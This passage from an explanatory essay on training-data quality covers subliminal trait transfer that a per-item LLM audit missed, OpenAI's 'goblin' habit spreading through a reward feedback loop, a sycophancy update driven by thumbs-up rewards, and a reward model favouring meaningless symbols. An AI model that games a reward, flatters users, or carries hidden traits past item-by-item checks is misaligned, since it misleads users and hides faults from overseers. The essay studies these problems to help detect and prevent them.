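The experiment still shows that checking data item by item can fail. A language model that audited the records did not prevent the transfer, because each record was harmless when read alone. The filter also removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's records but almost none of the comparison teachers', which left the biased teacher's data with a different mixture of tasks. Reading more records would not reveal such a pattern. Developers have to compare the trained student with a model trained without the suspect data, or examine the student's internals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses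 Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies the acquired trait from the changes that LoRA made to the model.

### Errors that return in the next model

In the other pipelines, a mistake mostly affects one letter, patient or post, although a wrong heading in MEDLINE also affects later searches. A mistake in training data changes a model's behaviour, and that model may then write or judge the data for the next model.

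OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The automatic reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per answer as in ChatGPT's other answers.

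The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured mentions of the creatures, the model mentioned them more, and some of its answers became training examples that reinforced the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. By then it had begun to train GPT-5.5, which had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in its coding tool.

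Users and employees, rather than any routine test, found the problem. They could spot it because "goblin" is a rare word that anyone can count. A slight tendency to agree with the user, or to recommend one kind of medicine, would be much harder to notice.

A simple formula shows when a fault grows in such a loop. Suppose a fraction b of a model's answers have the fault, training on those answers multiplies the fraction by k, and a share h of the training data comes from people who do not have the fault. The next model's fraction is then k × (1 − h) × b. If k is 1.2 and h is zero, a fault in 1% of answers reaches about 6% after ten rounds. If h is 20%, it shrinks to about 0.7%. The numbers are invented, and real training is less regular, but they illustrate why a modest share of fresh human data can be worth far more than a break-even calculation for any single label would suggest. The human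 data helps in this way only if the people who produce it do not share the fault.

### How reliable people are

People's ratings can be biased in one direction, just as a model's labels can. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

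Human labellers also disagree with each other. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists inconsistency, along with cost and delay, as a common problem of labelling by hand. In Google's study, the raters' agreement in ranking answers was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing a hurried and poorly paid rater with a good model may therefore improve the labels, and there is no reason to assume a label is correct merely because a person gave it.

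A few careful people can still find faults in a sample or explain faults that a test has found. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained models often put meaningless symbols at the end of a summary, possibly because the reward model gave such summaries higher scores, and removed the symbols before the human evaluation. Penedo and colleagues at first removed duplicates across all their web snapshots at once, but this hardly helped. To find out why, they took an old snapshot and trained one model on the 10% they had kept and another on text from the 90% they had removed. The second model did better, and when they read the pages, they saw that the kept part had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They then changed the method for all 96 snapshots.

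People can find faults that are visible in a single item, such as keyword lists, by reading an audit sample. To detect a slight bias, they need to label the same items without seeing the model's answers, then compare their totals with the model's. At the 2026 price of $1 to $10 a label, 1,000 human labels cost $1,000 to $10,000. A million AI labels at just under a cent each cost about $10,000, so the human check would at most roughly double the bill.
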